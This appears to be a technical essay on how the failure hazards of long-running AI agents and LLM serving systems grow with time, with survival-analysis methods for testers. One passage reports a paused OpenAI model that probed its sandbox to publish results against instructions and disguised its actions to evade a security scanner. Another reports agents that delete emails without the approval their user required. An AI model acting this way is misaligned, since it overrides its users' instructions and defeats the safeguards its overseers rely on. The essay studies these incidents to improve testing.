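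The median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers dated the failure to the final answer or the end of the run. They also studied only failed runs, so their data cannot give a failure rate at any age. Still, if a test stops halfway, some runs that look clean may already contain the error that would have made them fail, so testers should examine the work in progress as well as count failures.

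Other agents recover from errors fairly often. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) includes a manual analysis of 36 tasks in which agents work through a computer's command line. Depending on how the agent had been trained, 39% to 44% of successful runs contained an error that the agent noticed and repaired. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered, and the difference may be due to feedback. A failed command usually prints an error message, but a wrong balance in a ledger looks like any other number. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, fits this explanation. Most agents there eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they struggled to retain details over long runs when no error message prompted them.

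This mechanism is hard to study from ordinary logs, because difficult tasks produce both first errors and later ones. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that difference must come from files that were already hard to edit. They also cite a more convincing comparison that holds the model and the task fixed, in which one unusual tool call raised the chance of another deviation in the next call by 22.7 percentage points.

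### Instructions lost in a long history

A user may state a rule once and expect it to hold for the rest of the conversation. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that return to a task after many unrelated exchanges. In its main example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email, and the agent complies. Much later, the user asks it to continue the clean-up but doesn't repeat the rule, and the agent starts deleting emails without approval.

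Shen and colleagues built 103 such scenarios, none of which involves an attack or a malicious user. Each has four versions, which vary whether the rule appears in the current request or only earlier in the history, and whether the history is short or long. GPT-5.5 completed the task while breaking the rule in 12.4% of cases when the rule appeared only in a long history, and in 1.0% of cases in each of the other three versions.

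When the history was long and the rule was not repeated, four other models accessed through commercial services broke the rule in 8.9% to 9.7% of cases, and a small model that the researchers ran themselves broke it in 31.1%. One of the four, Qwen-3.6, already broke the rule in 5.8% of cases with short histories, so length explains less of its problem.

A short test would have put GPT-5.5's violation rate at about 1%. Testers can find the higher rate without running long live conversations by loading a saved history before the request. They can also vary the history's length to learn whether the risk grows steadily or jumps at some point, which comparing only short and long histories cannot show.

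The best measure of running time for this failure is the number of opportunities to break the rule. A thousand turns of small talk, for example, give an agent no chance to delete an email without permission. If the probability of a violation at each opportunity is at least ε, regardless of what happened before, the probability of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If GPT-5.5's 12.4% rate applied each time a user resumed such a task, 73% of users who did so ten times would experience at least one violation.

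Shen and colleagues prove that a violation is certain eventually if the lower limits on these probabilities add up to infinity. A fixed limit above zero meets this condition, but limits that shrink quickly do not. If the probability halves at every opportunity, for example, the total stays finite and some runs may never break the rule. Some remaining risk therefore does not by itself make failure inevitable. The proof also does not establish how long a failure takes.

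Repeating the rule seems to help a great deal. Shen and colleagues tested a safeguard that stores rules outside the conversation, adds the relevant ones to each new request and checks every proposed action against them. With it, they observed no violations by GPT-5.5. Designers who use a similar safeguard have good reason to expect a failure rate that rises less as conversations grow longer, but they still need to test with long histories because the safeguard may fail to identify which rule applies.

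Forgotten goals can also reduce success on ordinary tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes web agents that succeeded in 40% to 50% of short tasks but in fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history. The model still had the necessary information, but the agents mostly lost track of their objective or got stuck in loops.

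In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied how the causes of failure change with task length. They introduced a benchmark, HORIZON, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks. They measured a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it, so an agent that repeats itself does not make an easy task look long. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps in the middle or combining several tasks into one.

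In HORIZON, planning and memory problems came to dominate the failures as tasks grew longer. An AI model assigned most of the causes, and its labels agreed well with human experts' labels on a sample of 40 runs. This shift in causes is a reason to doubt that an error rate measured on short tasks describes long ones. But HORIZON compares tasks of different lengths and does not track how the chance of failure changes during a run. Longer tasks may need harder plans from the first step.

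### Stored state that outgrows the agent

Long runs also give an agent more to keep track of, such as open orders, changed files and promises to customers. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, found that performance can collapse suddenly as this load grows. They tested agents on three simulated tasks: navigating rooms, calling tools in the right order and moving objects between containers. They varied how many facts the agent had to track and how strongly those facts depended on one another, while limiting every run to 40 steps.

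In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with a state size of 5 and never with a size of 20 or more. A finer search showed that its success rate dropped at a size of about 14. For three other models, the drop came at sizes ranging from about 10 to 19. The agents kept a written record of the situation, which the researchers compared with the true state after each step. For some failed runs near the drop, the researchers could tell both when the record became seriously wrong and when the agent took its first invalid action. In 71% to 78% of these runs, the record became seriously wrong first, typically two steps earlier.

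The sudden drop in these experiments appeared when the researchers increased the size of the state under a fixed step limit. In a secondary analysis, task length also had a statistically significant effect. Even without that effect, the collapse happens late in products whose state keeps growing. An agent that starts with five items to track and gains one every hour would have 14 after nine hours, but a one-hour test would reach only six, well below the dangerous range. The hazard would stay close to zero for most of a working day and then rise steeply.

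There is some reason to doubt that ability falls as abruptly as these results suggest. Song and Cai chose the object-moving task for their main experiments partly because pilot runs had shown large drops in success as they strengthened the dependencies. That choice made a sharp drop more likely, although the other two tasks gave broadly similar results. They also argue that gradually accumulating errors would produce a smooth decline, but success over 40 steps is very sensitive to accuracy at each step. If every step must be right, a decline in accuracy from 99.5% to 95% cuts success from 82% to 13%. A steep drop in completed tasks could therefore reflect a fairly gentle loss of ability. In either case, test designers cannot tell from a test with five stored items what happens with 20.

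The evidence does not support a full context window as a general explanation for failures in long runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe results from Vending-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that went off course because the agent misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into loops, and these breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling. The results are old and newer models may do much better, but the results show that testers should not base the length of a test solely on how long the context takes to fill.

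Shortening the context does not reliably help either. Mittal compared three ways of presenting the same operations: one at a time with the full history, one at a time with a shortened history and a summary of the current state, and all at once. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fell by about 36% with the full history and by 50% with the shortened one. When all the operations were presented at once, the odds fell at about the same rate as with the full history, but from a lower starting point. Mittal concludes that the decline is driven by the number of steps rather than the length of the context.

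That conclusion is too strong, because shortening the history also removes earlier work that may have helped the model. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite effect in their addition task, where removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning. The results would be consistent if trimming helps when it removes mistakes and hurts when it removes useful work. Designers who plan to trim or summarise conversations should therefore test their own product with and without the change, over the longest conversations they expect.

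A growing history can also slow an agent down and lead to more errors. Albayaydh and colleagues report that coding agents in long conversations increasingly reread files they had already processed, repeated tool calls that had failed, and wrote redundant summaries, all of which lengthen the history further. Such a loop would raise the chance of failure in each successive hour of operation, and the repeated steps would appear in the logs before any task failed.

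### Persistence at a blocked action

A longer run can be more dangerous even if the agent doesn't get worse, because it gives the agent more attempts at something it is not supposed to do. If each attempt has a constant 0.5% chance of getting past a security control, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5% after ten attempts and 63% after 200. The hazard per attempt is constant here, but the hazard per hour may be zero until the agent first meets the control, and then depends on how often it tries. The hourly hazard will rise if the agent learns from failed attempts and fall if it runs out of ideas or gives up.

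The best-documented case is the long-running model that OpenAI paused after limited internal use. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

In one case, the model had found a faster way to train a small language model as part of a public competition. It had been told to post the results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service, but the competition's rules called for a public submission, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then published the result. Earlier models had given up on the public submission. A half-hour test of the new model might have recorded only failed attempts.

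In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its assigned problem. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised its actions to get past the scanner and said so in its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that each action in a long run can look acceptable even though the sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

During the pause, OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents and introduced a monitor that reviews the whole run, can pause it and alerts the user. It also gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It trained the new model on this ability and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer. This suggests that forgetting instructions may have contributed to the problem, along with persistence.

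Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. That incident looks minor if judged by its outcome, but a designer might reasonably classify it by what the command could have done. OpenAI also notes that the model may not attempt the same action in a replay, so an uneventful replay is weak evidence that a safeguard works.

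OpenAI then restored limited internal access under continued monitoring. In its July 2026 account, it said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It did not say how many runs or hours this covered.

OpenAI also did not publish failure rates for runs of different lengths. Its account shows that the evaluations missed important failures, but not that failures became more likely as a run went on. Each attempt to get past a restriction may have had the same chance of success, and the evaluations may have been too short to include many attempts. The evaluations may also have lacked the situations that trigger these failures, such as a blocked connection combined with conflicting instructions. If so, longer evaluations would have missed the failures too. Testers can distinguish these possibilities by including such situations and recording the time of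 every attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

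## How a brief overload becomes a lasting failure

The furniture shop's monthly email brings in 5,000 conversations an hour for 20 minutes. A server that can't keep up will slow down during the surge. Some systems then stay slow for hours instead of clearing the backlog, even though traffic has returned to a level they handled comfortably before. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) described this pattern and proposed a common framework for it.

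A *metastable failure* is a degraded state that continues after the disturbance that caused it has ended. This disturbance, called the *trigger*, could be a burst of visitors, a faulty update or a power cut. Feedback called the *sustaining effect* then keeps the system degraded. For example, slow replies can create extra work, which slows replies further.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) uses the framework to distinguish three states. In the stable state, load is low enough that the system recovers from temporary overloads. In the vulnerable state, the system copes with its normal load, but a large enough trigger can push it into the metastable failure state, where it is permanently overloaded and completes very little useful work. Charapko (2024) gives the example of an imaginary service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives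 750. If a spike pushes the service into metastable failure, it doesn't recover when the load returns to 750, and operators have to cut the load below 500.

Companies often run vulnerable systems on purpose because it is cheaper. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the company can serve 3,000 a second with the same database. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

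Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, some of which they consider only plausible cases. At least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade fit the pattern, and the longest incident in the collection lasted over three days. These figures can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because companies mostly publish reports about severe outages. Brooker (2021) thinks Bronson and colleagues overstated the novelty of the idea, which was already well known in fields such as control engineering and operations research. If anything, this earlier knowledge makes the mechanism more believable.

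### The retry storm

Retrying was the most common sustaining effect in the collection, and it kept more than half of the incidents going. A program that waits too long for an answer gives up and sends the same request again, so a server that slows down receives more requests.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, measured this with three language models running on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving them. The call rate was normally 60% of the server's capacity, rose to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then returned to 60%. Each client gave up after two minutes and tried again, up to three times.

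Without retries, all three models recovered within the 12 minutes that followed. With retries, none of them delivered a response to any call that arrived in that period. When every attempt times out, each call leads to four attempts, so calls arriving at 0.6 of capacity create work at 2.4 times capacity. The server was busy the whole time. With one model, Qwen2.5-7B, it completed work at over 95% of its capacity, but nearly all of that work was for clients that had already stopped waiting.

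The size of the surge mattered because of the two-minute limit. The large surge left a backlog that would take about 182 seconds to clear at full capacity, so new calls timed out before the server reached them. A surge at 1.5 times capacity left about 54 seconds of backlog, and every model recovered despite retries. At twice capacity the backlog was about 107 seconds, close to the limit, and two of the three models recovered. Each combination of model and surge size had only one run, so the exact surge size at which models stop recovering is uncertain.

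Zhang and Wang found that service still didn't recover when the server abandoned work for clients that had left, because new attempts typically reached the front of the queue less than half a second before their own time limit. Attaching each retry to the work already in progress did restore service. Simulated clients in a test therefore need to retry in the same way as real ones. A test in which clients send each request only once can't reveal a retry storm.

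### The cache loop in agent serving

AI agents create another loop, which needs no retries. An agent alternates between calling a language model and using tools, and each model call sends the whole conversation so far. To avoid processing the old text again, the server keeps the intermediate calculations for that text in a *prefix cache* in GPU memory. When memory runs short, the server normally deletes the entries that have gone unused the longest.

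Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, measured how long it takes to read the input for the next call about halfway through a session, with 21,600 tokens of context. It takes about 0.15 seconds if the old text is still in the cache and about two seconds if it isn't.

When replies slow down, sessions take longer to finish. New sessions keep arriving, so more are open at once, and their combined text no longer fits in the cache. The server deletes one session's entries to make room for another's, then has to recompute them when the first session makes its next call. Recomputing them slows every reply further and keeps sessions open even longer.

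Huang and Liu tracked this in one of their runs. Before a surge, the open sessions needed about 60% of the cache. Ten minutes after the surge began, they needed 140%, and by the end of the run, more than an hour later, they needed 480%. The text the server recomputed rose from about 1,100 to 6,400 tokens a second. In an otherwise identical run without the surge, demand never exceeded 83% of the cache.

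### Two experiments with surges

To test whether a surge causes lasting harm, Huang and Liu ran 12 pairs of 90-minute runs with a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on vLLM. In both runs of a pair, the same base sessions arrived at the same times, at an average rate of 0.035 a second (about two a minute). This was around 70% of what the server could sustain with a working cache. In one run of each pair, extra sessions raised arrivals to 2.5 times the usual rate for five minutes, starting at minute 15.

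In nine of the 12 pairs, only the run with the surge collapsed, and it stayed degraded to the end. Both runs collapsed in two pairs, and neither did in one. The run without a surge was never the only one to collapse. If surges made no difference, a split as lopsided as nine to zero would occur about 0.4% of the time. In the collapsed runs, the server found about 10% of the text in its cache, compared with 95% in the healthy runs, and ended with over 100 open sessions instead of fewer than ten.

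Ordinary overload doesn't explain this. When the researchers turned off the prefix cache and applied a surge at a load suited to the slower server, the backlog shrank once the surge ended. Slow-finishing extra sessions don't fully explain it either. In seven of the 11 degraded runs with a surge, those sessions had all finished and the cache still hadn't recovered.

The effect of a surge depends on the sessions already open when it begins, as well as on its size. Surges that happened to add 11 and 13 sessions caused collapses, while one that added 17 did not. Lasting failure can also occur without a surge. Emptying the cache and interrupting running requests, as a restart does, left one of five runs degraded at a slightly higher base load. When Huang and Liu replaced short sessions with long ones without a surge, both uncontrolled runs collapsed.

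*When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently reports the same failure in a different setup. The experiments used a larger model on SGLang, another open-source serving program, with one GPU reading the input and another writing the output. Sessions arrived at 3.3 a minute, each replaying a recorded run of an agent working on command-line tasks. The server recovered within 20 minutes from a ten-minute surge that raised arrivals by a third, but stayed degraded for the remaining hour after a surge of the same length that doubled them.

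Lu and colleagues report *goodput*, the number of sessions per hour that finish without excessive delay. Among sessions that arrived in the hour after the larger surge, goodput was 17 an hour, about 88% below the 138 in the run without a surge. The typical wait for the first word of a reply rose from 0.2 seconds to about a minute. But after the surge ended, the server still completed 80% as many model calls as it did in the run without one, so a tester who counted only completed calls would have seen a moderate slowdown.

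The danger also would not have shown up in common warning signs, because the server was using only about a twelfth of its capacity for reading input before the surge.

To find out what kept the server slow, Lu and colleagues did two runs with a different surge, of short sessions arriving at four times the base rate. In one run, they ended all the surge's sessions at minute 25, and service recovered within two minutes. In the other, they let those sessions finish. By the time the last one was done, so many ordinary sessions had accumulated that the server stayed degraded, and their number was still growing at minute 90. This is only one pair of runs, but the intervention is direct evidence that leftover sessions sustain the failure.

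Huang and Liu's recovery experiments support the same explanation. Limiting new sessions restored only one of seven collapsed servers. Pausing enough open sessions for the rest to fit in the cache restored all seven within six minutes.

Both teams used simulated or replayed sessions on small installations, and neither shows how often a brief overload becomes a lasting failure in real services. Huang and Liu also tested without automatic scaling, which might help some servers recover. Extra memory may only delay the collapse. When they gave the cache extra space in ordinary computer memory, four of six runs with a surge still collapsed, but at 40 to 60 minutes instead of 20 to 25. A half-hour test would have missed these collapses.

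### Why one load can have two outcomes

Lu and colleagues describe the number of open sessions with a simple equation:

dN/dt = λ − X(N)/K.

Here N is the number of open sessions, including those waiting for a tool, and dN/dt is how fast that number changes. New sessions arrive at rate λ. When N sessions are open, the server completes X(N) model calls per unit of time. A session takes K calls on average, so sessions finish at rate X(N)/K.

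When few sessions are open, each additional session adds calls and raises the finishing rate. Past a certain point, the sessions no longer fit in the cache, each call takes more computation, and the finishing rate falls. Because the finishing rate rises and then falls as N grows, a constant arrival rate can equal it at two different values of N.

Suppose that around its peak throughput, a server with N open sessions finishes 3 − 0.01(N − 20)² sessions a minute. Its maximum is three a minute, with 20 sessions open. If 2.1 sessions arrive each minute, arrivals and completions balance at about 10.5 open sessions and again at about 29.5.

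The lower balance is stable. With 15 sessions open, the server finishes 2.75 a minute, which is more than arrive, so the number open falls back towards 10.5. With eight open, it finishes only 1.56 a minute, so the number rises. The upper balance is unstable. If a surge leaves 25 sessions open, the server still finishes 2.75 a minute and recovers. If a surge leaves 32 open, at the same base load, the server finishes only 1.56 a minute, and the backlog grows until the server collapses.

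As the base load rises, the two balance points move closer together, so a smaller surge can push the system from one to the other. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, with one input server and three output servers, a surge that quadrupled arrivals caused a collapse when the base load was half what would overwhelm the system without a surge. When the base load was close to that limit, a 50% increase in arrivals was enough. In two traces of real traffic, the busiest ten minutes exceeded the hourly average by 16% to 49%. Ordinary variation should therefore be a risk mainly for services that run near their limit, while other services should be at risk mainly from unusual events such as the shop's marketing email.

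The equation leaves out what is stored in the cache. In the simulations, collapsed servers found 26% to 37% of the text in their cache, while healthy servers with about the same amount of open work found 81% to 93%. Reducing the number of sessions to just below the unstable balance may therefore not be enough for the server to recover, because it first has to rebuild the lost entries.

### When a collapsed server can recover

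Once the cache stops working, the server has to recompute the whole conversation at every turn. Huang and Liu use S for the total time needed to serve one session this way. From separate runs with caching turned off, they estimated that a turn takes about 0.146 milliseconds per token of context. Their sessions have 25 turns and grow from 6,000 to 37,000 tokens, so a turn takes about 3.1 seconds on average, and S is about 78 seconds of the engine's full capacity.

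The backlog can shrink only if

λ < 1/S.

With S at 78 seconds, this is about 0.013 sessions a second. With a working cache, the server can sustain roughly 0.05. At any load between those two figures, it may stay healthy or remain stuck, depending on what happened earlier. At the experiment's base load of 0.035, operators would have to cut traffic by more than 60% before the backlog could shrink.

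Huang and Liu tested this by collapsing the server and then lowering the arrival rate. The remaining work shrank at 0.006 sessions a second, stayed about level at 0.010, and grew at 0.014 and 0.018, which fits the predicted threshold of 0.013 well. But even at the lowest rate, the cache had not recovered when the researchers stopped watching, up to two hours later, so meeting the condition, though necessary, doesn't guarantee a quick recovery.

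In Lu and colleagues' simulations, recovery from an overload depended heavily on the load that followed. Several runs had the same history, including a surge that quadrupled arrivals, and differed only in the traffic afterwards. On servers without extra cache memory, every run recovered when arrivals fell to 10% of the overload rate, but none recovered at 20%. The same servers had been running at 50% before the surge.

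### Collapse without a surge

Two of Huang and Liu's 12 runs without a surge also collapsed, after 25 and 30 minutes. Sessions arrive at random, so they occasionally cluster. The number of open sessions usually soon falls back, but a large enough cluster can push it past the unstable balance.

A physical comparison helps here. Picture a ball in a valley that small random pushes keep shaking. The bottom of the valley is the stable balance, which I will write as Nₛ, and the top of the ridge beside it is the unstable balance, Nᵤ. The height of the ridge above the valley floor is the *barrier*, B. For the server, its height is

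B = ∫ (X(N)/K − λ) dN, from Nₛ to Nᵤ.

This adds up the server's spare finishing capacity at every number of open sessions between the two balances.

The physicist Hendrik Kramers derived a formula in 1940 for how often such a ball escapes. In the version that applies here, the escape rate r is approximately

r = (√(a·b) / 2π) · exp(−B/q).

Here a is how much the finishing rate rises per additional session at the stable balance, and b is how much it falls per additional session at the unstable one. They determine how quickly the server returns to the stable balance and moves away from the unstable one. The strength of the random pushes is q, defined as half the variance they add to N per unit of time. If sessions arrive and finish independently at random, q is about equal to λ. The average time until a collapse is 1/r.

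At a fixed load, none of these quantities depends on how long the server has been running. The hazard is low just after a fresh start, while sessions build up, and then stays roughly constant. Fairly short runs are therefore enough, if each continues well past the settling period.

The load has a far stronger effect, because the barrier sits inside an exponential. For the imaginary server above, the formula gives these results:

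| Arrivals per minute | Share of peak finishing rate | B/q | Average time to collapse | Chance of collapse in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 60% | 9.7 | 340 days | 0.3% |
| 2.1 | 70% | 5.4 | 5 days | 17% |
| 2.4 | 80% | 2.6 | 9 hours | 93% |

A third more traffic makes collapse about 900 times as frequent. Even thousands of hours of testing at the average load can therefore reveal very little about the busiest hour.

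The hazard also rises over time if something gradually lowers the barrier. For example, customer notes may grow and make every conversation longer, or a memory leak may leave less room for the cache. If B/q falls by 0.1 every hour in the middle row of the table, the hazard grows by about 10% an hour and is 11 times as high after a day. The chance of collapse within the day rises from 17% to 55%, but the chance in the first hour stays at about 0.8%, so the difference would be hard to detect in one-hour tests.

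These numbers illustrate the mechanism and should not be used as forecasts. The formula assumes many small, independent pushes, but real traffic often comes in bursts. It is also only approximate when the barrier is low, as in the last row. Huang and Liu used a model of random arrivals to predict the time to collapse, and their prediction was too pessimistic by a factor of about ten. Designers therefore have to measure the collapse rate at the loads that matter. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using queueing models, simulators and emulated services to narrow down those loads first.

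Some delayed collapses don't involve a barrier. Huang and Liu also tested a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with sessions modelled on recorded coding tasks. At 0.03 arrivals a second, all four runs without a surge collapsed after 25 to 35 minutes, so a 20-minute test would have missed all four collapses.

If escapes happened randomly at a constant rate, the chance of all four falling in that ten-minute period would be below 1 in 4,000, whatever the rate, although choosing the period after seeing the results slightly overstates the evidence. A simpler explanation is that the load was slightly too high from the start and the server took half an hour to fill up. Huang and Liu also treat this load as more than the setup can sustain. At 0.035 a second, the server degraded after about 15 minutes, and at 0.025 one run lasted about 55 minutes, as expected if the server fills up faster under heavier load.

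The imaginary server shows why an overload can stay hidden for so long. If 3.1 sessions arrive each minute, the server can't keep up, because it finishes at most three. Yet the number of open sessions takes about 80 minutes to grow from 10 to 30, because arrivals barely exceed completions for most of that time. Testers can catch this early by checking whether the number of open sessions is still rising when the test ends.

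### Can the model itself be metastable?

Some researchers apply the same vocabulary to language models, suggesting that an agent might get stuck in a mistaken belief or a harmful line of reasoning. To justify the term, an experiment would have to disturb an agent briefly, remove the disturbance, and show that the agent still does worse than an undisturbed copy doing the same work. Sinha and colleagues came fairly close by planting errors, but the wrong answers stayed in the conversation, so the disturbance was never removed.

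Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, use the phrase "metastable belief dynamics" for agents that move between correct and incorrect pictures of their task. They reconstructed each agent's apparent beliefs from its log and compared them with the true state recorded by the test environment. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the estimated chance of leaving an incorrect state was 0.97, compared with 0.82 for leaving a successful one. The chance of leaving an incorrect state should be low if agents got trapped in wrong beliefs. Song and Cai accordingly describe these states as shallow and recoverable, so "metastable" is a poor fit.

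In a simulated retail service, errors came in longer bursts than they would if they were independent, and a model in which an agent switches between two states explained more of the pattern. This is evidence against treating every step as independent, but it doesn't show a sustaining effect, because a difficult stretch of a task can also produce several errors in a row.

In a controlled puzzle, Song and Cai could predict collapse almost perfectly from the amount of stress they had added. In the retail tasks, naturally occurring signs of stress were much weaker predictors, about as good as task difficulty. Sudden collapse under greater stress also differs from metastability, in which the agent fails to recover after the stress is removed.

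Carson (2025), in *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality*, offers a mathematical model of how a language model's reasoning might become more and more toxic or biased. It contains no measurements of any language model. Severity, x, runs from 0 to 1 and changes through random noise and an average drift of

μ(x) = αx(1 − x) − βx² + γ.

The first term describes how existing bias reinforces itself, with strength α. The second describes how safety training counteracts it, with strength β, and γ is a small constant tendency for bias to appear. Carson argues that when α exceeds β, severity can pass a critical threshold and grow uncontrollably.

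The equation doesn't have such a threshold. When γ is positive, the drift is positive at zero severity and crosses zero at only one positive value of the severity x. Severity tends to rise below that value and fall above it, so there is only one stable level. With α = 3, β = 1 and γ = 0.01, that level is around 0.75. Swapping α and β lowers it to about 0.26. The stable level rises smoothly as self-reinforcement grows, and two conversations with the same settings would drift towards the same level whatever their history.

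A different equation with two stable levels could produce the behaviour that Carson describes, and Kramers' formula would then apply to it. Someone would still need to measure the drift in real conversations to find out whether it has two stable levels. Nobody has yet tested an agent's beliefs or values as Huang and Liu tested servers, by giving them identical work before and after a temporary disturbance. Testers have good reason to look for metastable failures in the software that serves a model, but it is still a hypothesis that the model's own behaviour can fail in this way.

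## Telling from run data whether the failure rate rises

The mechanisms described so far should produce different hazard patterns, and testers can estimate the hazard from their run records to see which pattern it follows. The main source of error is combining runs on different tasks, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even when the hazard for each task is constant or rising.

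### What to record

The basic record of a run is how long it lasted on the chosen clock and whether it failed. Testers should also note why each censored run ended and which task it was on, because the best evidence about the hazard comes from repeating the same task.

The methods below assume that a censored run was as likely to fail soon as the runs that continued. Stopping every run at eight hours meets this assumption, but stopping runs because they seem likely to fail removes failures that were about to happen and makes the system seem more reliable. Runs that end because they finish their work can also bias the results. If easy tasks take an hour and hard ones take eight, only hard tasks remain late in the test, and the hazard appears to rise for a reason unrelated to running time.

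### A survival curve by hand

In a hypothetical example, testers observe 12 runs of a coding agent for up to eight hours each. Six runs fail, two finish their tasks early, and the testers stop the other four at hour eight. The two runs that finish early have no chance to fail in the later hours, so the share of runs that do not fail, 50%, is not a sound estimate of the chance of surviving eight hours.

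The Kaplan–Meier method, published in 1958, handles this by looking at each failure in turn. It takes the share of the runs still going that did not fail at that moment, and multiplies these shares together:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all failure times up to t,

where d is the number of failures at that time and n is the number of runs still going just before it.

| Hour | What happened | Runs still going just before | Estimated survival afterwards |
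|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Failure | 12 | 11/12 = 0.917 |
| 3.0 | Task finished | 11 | 0.917 |
| 3.5 | Failure | 10 | 0.917 × 9/10 = 0.825 |
| 5.5 | Failure | 9 | 0.825 × 8/9 = 0.733 |
| 6.0 | Task finished | 8 | 0.733 |
| 6.5 | Failure | 7 | 0.733 × 6/7 = 0.629 |
| 7.0 | Failure | 6 | 0.629 × 5/6 = 0.524 |
| 7.5 | Failure | 5 | 0.524 × 4/5 = 0.419 |
| 8.0 | Four runs stopped | 4 | 0.419 |

The estimated chance of surviving eight hours is 42%, but with so few runs, the estimate could easily be wrong by 30 percentage points in either direction.

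The estimated hazard in an interval is the number of failures divided by the hours the runs operated in that interval. In the first four hours, the 12 runs operated for a total of 43.5 hours and two failed, giving a hazard of 4.6% per hour. In the second four hours, the remaining runs operated for 28.5 hours and four failed, giving 14% per hour. Dividing those four failures by 48 hours, as if all 12 runs had operated throughout the second interval, would have given only 8.3% per hour.

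### Fitting constant and Weibull hazards

The hazard in this example seems to triple, but that estimate rests on only six failures. Comparing how well a constant-hazard model and a changing-hazard model fit the data shows how strong the evidence for a change is.

A run that fails at time t contributes h(t)S(t) to the likelihood, which measures how well a model accounts for the data. A censored run contributes only S(t). Since S(t) is exp(−H(t)), the logarithm of the likelihood is

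ln L = (sum of ln h(t) over the failures) − (sum of H(t) over all runs).

For a constant hazard, the best estimate is the number of failures divided by total operation. Here that is 6/72, or 8.3% per hour. For a Weibull hazard with a given k, the best scale satisfies

sᵏ = (sum of tᵏ over all runs) / (number of failures).

A computer can try many values of k and keep the one with the highest likelihood. In the example, that value is about 2.0. The squared times add up to 492, so s² is 492/6 = 82 and s is about 9.1 hours.

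The Weibull model always fits at least as well as the constant-hazard model, which is its special case k = 1, so a better fit alone doesn't justify the extra parameter. Its ln L is −19.5, against −20.9 for the constant hazard. Twice the difference is 2.8, which is below 3.84, the value that would be exceeded in about 5% of large data sets if the hazard were constant. The rise could therefore well be due to chance. The same criterion gives a 95% interval for k of roughly 0.9 to 3.9.

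The two models give similar predictions within the eight hours. At eight hours, the constant-hazard model predicts that 51% of runs survive and the Weibull model predicts 46%. At 24 hours, they predict 14% and 0.1%. A tester cannot determine from the 12 runs which 24-hour prediction is more accurate.

It's also worth plotting ln(−ln S(t)) against ln t, using the Kaplan–Meier estimates. Under a Weibull model, the points should lie near a straight line with slope k. A clear bend means a single k doesn't describe the whole run.

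### Estimating the hazard step by step

A Weibull hazard can only rise, fall or stay level. If a system has one dangerous period early on and another much later, a discrete-time model is more suitable. It gives every step or turn its own hazard and estimates how other factors raise or lower it:

ln(h/(1 − h)) = αₜ + βx.

Here h is the chance of failing at step t after surviving all earlier steps, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds of that failure. The number αₜ sets the baseline for the step, x describes the conditions of the run, and β measures their effect. An analyst makes one row for each step that a run attempts and marks whether the run failed there. A run that fails at step 7 therefore adds six rows without a failure and one with. The conditions can change from row to row, so testers can include the length of the conversation or the number of sessions open at each step.

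*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied this method to a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which children choose between one treat now and two later. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waited or took the smaller reward, which ended the run. The researchers counted taking the reward as a failure and treated runs in which the agent waited through all 20 steps as censored. They collected 84,540 runs with eight language models and varied the instructions. For example, telling an agent to act as a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of failure at each step by 8.65.

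About 6% of the runs failed at the first step, but about 82% lasted to the end. If the failure rate had stayed at 6% per step, only 28% would have lasted. Extrapolating from a very short test would have badly overstated the long-run risk for these runs.

The pattern also differed between models. GPT-4o-mini had a low and mostly flat hazard, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mainly in the first two or three steps. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a second rise from about step 14. A ten-step test would have missed the second rise. Bogdanov and colleagues saw these differences by plotting each model separately. Their main regression can't represent them because it uses the same pattern over time for every model and lets only the level vary. Analysts who suspect different patterns should fit a separate regression for each model or let the step effects vary by model.

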